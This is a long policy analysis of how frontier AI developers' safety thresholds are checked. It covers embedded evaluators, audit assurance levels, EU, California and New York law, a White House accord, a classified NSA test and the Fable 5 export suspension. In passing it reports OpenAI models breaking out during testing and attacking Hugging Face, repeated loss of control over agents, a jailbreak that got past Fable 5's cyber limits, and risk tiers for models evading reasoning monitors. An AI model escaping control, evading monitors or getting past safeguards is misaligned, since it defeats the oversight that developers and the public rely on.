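Before the autumn of 2026, outsiders usually had little time inside a developer's offices. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

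On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since done this quite differently.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

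This gives METR more freedom than it had in its spring review, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the weapons chapter of the August risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

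According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

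- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- **Transluce**, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
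- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

METR's assessment could let outsiders see training itself, which they cannot do by testing a finished model. But none of the four tasks is to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz makes the broader criticism that none of them is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

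Apollo also has less access than an OpenAI employee. It can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and it must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with staff the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

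OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A pilot is a reasonable start, particularly with people who may also work for competitors. But Altman had promised more, and Anthropic had agreed to broader access a month earlier.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who believe the two researchers may share less with evaluators, who often need staff to tell them which records to ask for.

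### Levels of assurance

Reviews that differ this much are hard to compare, and a reader may give a six-week study the same weight as a long investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best of existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
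| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same range of risks, taking still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, because it covered one model and relied on OpenAI's answers and benchmark scores. METR's position inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. Even an AAL-2 audit would not rule out a company deliberately hiding something, so calling these reviews "audits" can imply more certainty than anyone can currently provide.

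Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, which matters for a model still in training. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. A separate body would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if developers commission more audits. These contributors also know better than most how little access evaluators usually get.

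An auditor under this scheme would judge a developer against the developer's own safety policy, the law and the industry's best practice. The auditor could catch a company that misapplies its threshold, and METR may have caught one in November. The auditor would find it harder to challenge a threshold that is too high, because unless the law sets a lower one, the auditor can only compare it with the thresholds other developers have chosen.

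## What do laws and government agreements require of developers' thresholds?

None of the main European and American laws on frontier AI sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop training. The laws apply to developers based on computation and revenue, and require them to write their own thresholds. The European Commission can question what a developer has written and order it to reduce a risk. California, and New York from January 2027, mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers training directly, but it is voluntary.

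| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, by presumption | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | The same two figures | The six companies that signed |
| Who writes the safety threshold | The developer, in measurable tiers if it signs the Code | The developer | The developer | The companies, as internal standards |
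| Does it reach training? | The Code does; the Act's reach before release is disputed | As far as the developer's framework does | As far as the developer's framework does | Yes |
| Who can demand a change | The Commission | Nobody, short of a new law | Nobody, short of a new law | Nobody outside the company |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
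| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | September 2026 |

### What the compute figures do

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives examples of such risk, including large-scale harm and misuse in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that used less computation if it is just as capable. California's threshold is ten times higher and counts the computation used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Twenty thousand chips running at the speed assumed earlier would pass the European threshold after about two weeks and the Californian one after nearly five months.

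Passing either figure doesn't oblige a developer to pause. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a run will pass it, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training ends. California treats a company as a frontier developer once it begins a run of the required size. But only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework, according to Fortune (2026). A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very large model without having to publish a framework.

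Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing what to measure. Revenue makes sense as a measure if the aim is to spare small companies the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Tiers under the European Code

The AI Act's duties for these models mostly concern process. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a developer must test its model, including by trying to provoke misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. These duties still apply if the developer releases the model under an open licence. The Act does not specify how capable a model may become or how much risk is acceptable.

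The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory defines risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe a level of capability the model has not yet reached. The signatory also explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and should continue developing the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This is the closest the European rules come to a threshold for a training run, but the developer chooses the tiers, writes the test for acceptable risk and applies it.

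OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its European framework, shows how much room this leaves. OpenAI uses three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if it can reliably evade detection, including by staff or software monitoring its written reasoning. It reaches the third if monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has written no tiers for harmful manipulation because it thinks it can handle that risk better by monitoring models after release. Monitoring may be the best way to catch influence campaigns, but without tiers, no level of manipulative ability triggers stronger safeguards.

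When OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk, it considers the model's tier and how well the safeguards work, and allows a safety margin. It then records why it finds the risk acceptable and what might later invalidate that judgement. This record would help a regulator challenge the decision. But OpenAI's framework gives no figure for the margin or the acceptable risk, so the regulator would have to dispute OpenAI's reasoning instead of showing that the company had exceeded a limit.

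OpenAI's summary is weaker on outside evaluation than the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek help from independent evaluators. Under the Code, a signatory is expected to have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. OpenAI's full European framework may contain a firmer promise, but only the summary is public.

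The Code also requires companies to review their frameworks. OpenAI plans to assess its framework at least once a year and to consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is considered similarly safe or safer. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Material changes go to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Changes can take effect without the Commission's approval.

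### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and, if those are not enough, conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

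A recall would take a model off the European market. It would not directly stop a training run in California, but a developer that expected to lose its European customers would have a strong reason to heed regulators.

The Commission used the new powers within weeks. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers, but she did not name them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor joined informal talks with the Commission's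 AI Office.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than that. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the technology blog TIC's en la Web. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

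On 11 October Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not mean that the company has broken the law, and no fine, order or finding of a breach is publicly known to have followed. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying only on developers' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by Heise. Even with its own tests, the Commission would still be checking models against tiers that the developer wrote, unless it used its power to demand further safeguards.

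The Commission has not yet had to decide how far these powers reach into training. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the Code supports her because it mentions development. But read plainly, the Act does not cover a model that nobody has released or put to use. This matters in practice because the Commission's questions were prompted by incidents in which OpenAI's models broke out during tests. A developer could answer the questions voluntarily and still contest an order to change how it trains its models.

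Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has to check a model's release date as well as its abilities.

### State laws that enforce the developer's own plan

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. A year earlier, its governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then asked a group of scholars for advice. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their systems and others independently check their safety claims.

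California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. A large developer must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no misleading statements about following it. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, and it covers harm from developing a model as well as from releasing it. But it lets the developer choose the level of capability at which it will act, and change that level if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach.

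New York's RAISE Act is similar in structure to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's financial services department will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. These reports could put pressure on a company with a weak framework, but the office cannot change the company's thresholds itself.

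Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. California passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the state's new legislation creates a process for validating AI auditors. These laws cover who may check a developer and how often, but an auditor still needs a standard to check the developer against. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that would also include outside evaluation.

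In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against the original SB 53 bill, asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert told Fortune that the proposal might help prevent a disaster but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. A month before the proposal, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, and a duty to monitor would have addressed that failure more directly than a duty to publish a framework.

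### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over an OpenAI coding model shows how SB 53 works in practice. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model to reach the High threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put that protection in place and had therefore violated both its framework and SB 53.

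OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protection was necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report. Tests and staff judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

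The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it could not prove that the model lacked it. The group also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

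The critics have the stronger argument about timing. When a company publishes its safety report alongside a model, outsiders can learn how it interpreted its rule, but they can't object before it acts on that interpretation. OpenAI's interpretation is not absurd, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to escape its overseers. A court would have to decide whether the framework's text allowed that interpretation, not whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe, because SB 53 makes the company's own document the standard.

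No court has done so. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that experts raised the same question after the Hugging Face incident in July. The state is not known to have penalised OpenAI under SB 53 for the February release.

The Midas Project made a further allegation in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune report. The group argued that OpenAI had not published the risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra under its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI, which had assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework instead, denied breaking the law.

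That reply is reasonable for cyberattack, where the two documents nearly match. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk separately. However, OpenAI promises in the governance framework to document the results of risk assessments and publish details, but does not quite promise to publish a tier for every category. The outcome again depends on how a court would read a document that OpenAI drafted.

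### A lawsuit that relies on older law

California sued OpenAI over its safety practices on 16 November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

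IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's two claims rely on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Neither is brought directly under SB 53, but the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order to change how the company works.

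These older laws let the state challenge conduct that no threshold covered. Under nuisance law, the state can argue that the testing was too dangerous regardless of what OpenAI promised in its framework, whereas under SB 53 it would have to show that OpenAI departed from the framework or misled people about it. But a developer learns what the older laws require only after a court has ruled, perhaps years after the training run.

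OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's case includes more than 80 occasions when OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

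### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements, including a June 2026 order on government review of models before release. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

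- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

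The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

On 3 December officials met with the companies and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" in place, and it will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then, the White House said in a statement that CNA carried.

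Under the published wording, the companies write those standards themselves. The accord's signatories are to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and the December statement doesn't assign the job to any agency or outside body. The companies may also find it hard to write the standards together. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

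Under the timetable, the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due. This could be useful if the auditor helps improve a draft. But the auditor's task under the accord is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Larkfield, the invented developer, intended its monitoring to raise an alarm within a day, an auditor could confirm that the alarm works without asking whether a day is too long.

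Even so, the accord calls for monitoring during training, the period that the laws handle least well, and it explicitly mentions the kind of failure that occurred in July. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and political pressure but no fine.

### What happens when the law enforces the developer's own words

A law like SB 53 makes a promise more credible by attaching a penalty to breaking it. It also makes a precise promise riskier to write. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers are choosing between two sentences for its legal framework:

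- "We will move a training run to isolated computers when the model completes 60 of 100 simulated break-ins."
- "We will apply appropriate safeguards when our overall assessment indicates a significant increase in cyber risk."

The first sentence lets an employee, a journalist or the attorney general check whether Larkfield kept its commitment. With the second, Larkfield can argue that its assessment did not indicate a significant increase, or that its safeguards were appropriate. Both sentences could satisfy a law that requires a framework but sets no minimum for its thresholds. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second, even if the safety team intends to act at 60.

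The size of the penalty also matters. If moving the run would cost Larkfield $10 million and it sees a 50% chance of a $1 million fine for not moving it, the expected fine is only $500,000, which would not be enough on its own to persuade it to move. Larkfield might still keep the promise, because a court could count several violations and customers might leave.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up SB 53 as an instruction to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and follow it, changing it as needed. He meant that compliance should be easy, which made the alleged breach embarrassing. A developer can also make compliance easier by promising less in its plan.

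It is hard to prove why a company left a promise out of its legal document. OpenAI left out its promise to halt development of a Critical model, for example, but perhaps only because the law does not require such a promise.

Under the ban on misleading statements, however, a company that advertises strict safeguards while its legal framework promises little could face a claim that it deceived the public, which is part of California's case against OpenAI. The European Code applies more direct pressure, because it calls for measurable tiers and the Commission can question a vague answer. Neither remedy makes a developer choose a lower threshold, but the Commission could order further safeguards for a model still below the developer's threshold.

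## When have governments overruled a developer's own judgement?

The clearest case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newly released models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers for 19 days. The federal government also asked OpenAI to release a model in stages. In 2025, two state attorneys general secured conditions on who at OpenAI can stop a release. No government is publicly known to have stopped a training run or changed how a developer carried one out.

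### A classified threshold

On 2 June, ten days before it acted against Anthropic, the administration announced a voluntary system in Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

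A participating developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the government's 30 days may end well before the public release.

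The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a classification it thought wrong.

Under the order, an outside body sets a limit and tests models against it, which American developers had until then mostly done themselves. The developer still decides how to respond to the result, because the order doesn't require it to delay a covered model or add safeguards. It also keeps its own threshold. Suppose Larkfield has promised to act if its model completes 60 of 100 simulated break-ins, and the model completes 54. The NSA might set its limit at the equivalent of 45 or 70, and unless officials shared the figure, Larkfield could not plan a training run around it. Secrecy has some justification,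 since a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the limit.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the promise not to require licences does not address export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber abilities would be a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers a model for testing could therefore be giving the government grounds to restrict it.

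### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to finish the test and the rules for taking part. A White House official said they had completed the framework on time but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from invited companies met at the White House to review the final version, which they were not allowed to photograph.

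Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the government's 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Several offices would share the review.

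Those limits would restrict internal use, but probably only late in a model's development. The order allows developers to consult the government about unfinished models, but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. A company could therefore train a model for months and use it internally before the government tested it.

The framework also exempts models whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending it to such models. Review before release would arguably matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the copies once it is released.

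The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The version shown to companies had no process for publicly reporting incidents that occur before a model's release, such as the Hugging Face attack. One person familiar with the framework summed up its definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

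Semafor reported that some companies may stay out because they know so little about the system. Critics warn that the government, by keeping the rules private, may be deciding which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a voluntary review could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also says that the order provides no new money.

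### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to that model and to the more powerful Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

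The department used its export powers to impose a licence requirement on the two models by name. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in California. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the department's action the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The department's letter came ten days after the executive order had disclaimed any plan for mandatory licensing. The letter does not formally conflict with the order, because the disclaimer applied only to the order's section on frontier models.

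A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether the export rules allowed this. Customers receive a model's answers, not its weights, and the department's export bureau has said that being able to obtain technology does not by itself count as its release. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled information, but the letter did not identify any. The essay also considers another route, adding the models to the department's list of controlled items.

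The letter also gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's limits on certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Steptoe, the method got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

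Published accounts give different lengths for the suspension, partly because they count to different end dates. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, but customers did not regain Fable 5 until 1 July, so McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounds the gap to three weeks. Tech Jacks Solutions withdrew an earlier report that access had returned on 18 or 19 June, because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

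Anthropic accepted conditions that required it to search for security flaws in its own models, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The Commerce Department's AI testers also checked its new safety filter. The promise to coordinate launches may matter most in the long run, because it gives officials a say before Anthropic releases a model. Anthropic made that promise while officials were deciding whether to restore its best products.

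### GPT-5.6 Sol

The government treated OpenAI more gently. Within weeks of the order to Anthropic, OpenAI announced it would release GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request, starting with a restricted preview of Sol, its strongest version. The newsletter *Fables* contrasts this voluntary arrangement with the Fable order, which had no apparent timetable or clear justification.

The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI was under pressure to comply because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. The framework meant to govern such requests did not yet exist. Sol's preview ended without public terms like those that accompanied Fable's return, and it is less clear what persuaded the government that wider access was safe.

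METR had concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. If the government was concerned about hacking, that conclusion could not have resolved its concern. The case does show that officials can be worried enough to delay a model even when it falls below one of its developer's top thresholds.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, secured changes to who makes decisions at OpenAI as conditions for not opposing its restructuring. The company was turning its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit controlled that business, and the two states had authority over the nonprofit's charitable assets.

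OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also kept the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

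If OpenAI's managers rated a model below High and wanted to sell it, the committee could stop them without proving the rating wrong. This power can only make OpenAI more cautious, since it doesn't let the committee approve a model that fails the company's rules. In 2024, OpenAI had already given the committee authority to delay releases, so the attorneys general mainly made that authority harder to take away.

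The committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure, and most of its work is private. The public does not know whether it has ever stopped a release that managers wanted. Its explicit power to halt applies to releases, but its power to require safeguards could plausibly extend to a training run that it judged dangerous in itself.

### What each intervention changed

| Intervention | Developer's threshold | Finding about the model | Decision | Who decides | Stage affected |
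|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Unchanged, with a classified government threshold alongside it | The government makes its own | Left to the developer | The developer | Shortly before release |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unchanged | The government disagreed that the safeguards were adequate | Overruled | Commerce Department, until 30 June | After release, and internal use by foreign staff |
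| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | Unchanged | No published government finding | Changed at the government's request | OpenAI, under pressure | Release |
| Attorneys general's conditions | Unchanged | Unchanged | No particular decision | A nonprofit committee can overrule managers | Release, and possibly training |

The government overruled a developer outright only in the Fable case. None of the four interventions made a company rewrite a threshold. The Fable order came closest to affecting training, because it covered Anthropic's own staff. If foreign researchers were using the two models to help build the next one, losing access could have slowed them. But the order did not require Anthropic to stop training, and no known evidence shows that it delayed a run.

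The other governments with relevant powers have not gone further. The European Commission has asked developers for information, California's lawsuit against OpenAI is undecided, and the White House accord is voluntary. The pauses in training during 2026 were the companies' own decisions, though the prospect of government action may have influenced them.

### A real danger, handled without a published standard

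Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and a model that can find security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If officials believed that a jailbreak would give foreign users those abilities, the cautious choice was to cut off access first and argue about the details later. Waiting for a full investigation would have given attackers time to use the jailbreak.

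The Hugging Face attack in July made the general worry more credible, but it involved another company's models acting on their own, so it doesn't show that the jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious. Pointing out flaws in code is also routine defensive work, and the single reported example of exploitation is weak public evidence for withdrawing a model worldwide. The government may have had stronger evidence that it kept secret.

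Critics object mainly to how the government acted. Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started relying on the model. Lawfare reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already ended the Pentagon's work with Anthropic, celebrated the order as proof he had been right. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security.

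The later request to OpenAI weakens the theory that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order that took effect immediately. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether the two models posed different dangers or the government treated the companies differently for other reasons.

Anthropic also had no clear way to contest the order quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but that would probably have taken longer than the suspension lasted. It negotiated instead while its products were offline.

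A narrower measure might have worked. The government accepted a new filter and promises about monitoring as terms for Fable's return, and it could have asked for both while Anthropic restricted only the cybersecurity tasks in question. Officials may not have known on 12 June that a filter would be enough, so a brief emergency suspension is easier to defend than one that lasted 18 days without a published explanation.

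As a remedy, Lawfare proposes that Congress decide whether frontier models need licences and, if so, under what conditions. In the meantime, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence about AI instead of faith in institutions. A secret government test doesn't meet that standard, because outsiders must trust the NSA's finding much as they had to trust the developer's before.

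## How far does the comparison between biology and AI hold?

Biologists and AI developers both wrote the first limits on their own work before anyone had measured the danger. The comparison weakens after that, because biologists could study one weakened bacterium for years, while AI developers replace their models every few months and compete for customers and investors. Banks and aircraft makers have commercial incentives more like those of AI developers, and regulators have trusted both industries to assess some of their own risks.

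### What the authors of the rules stood to gain

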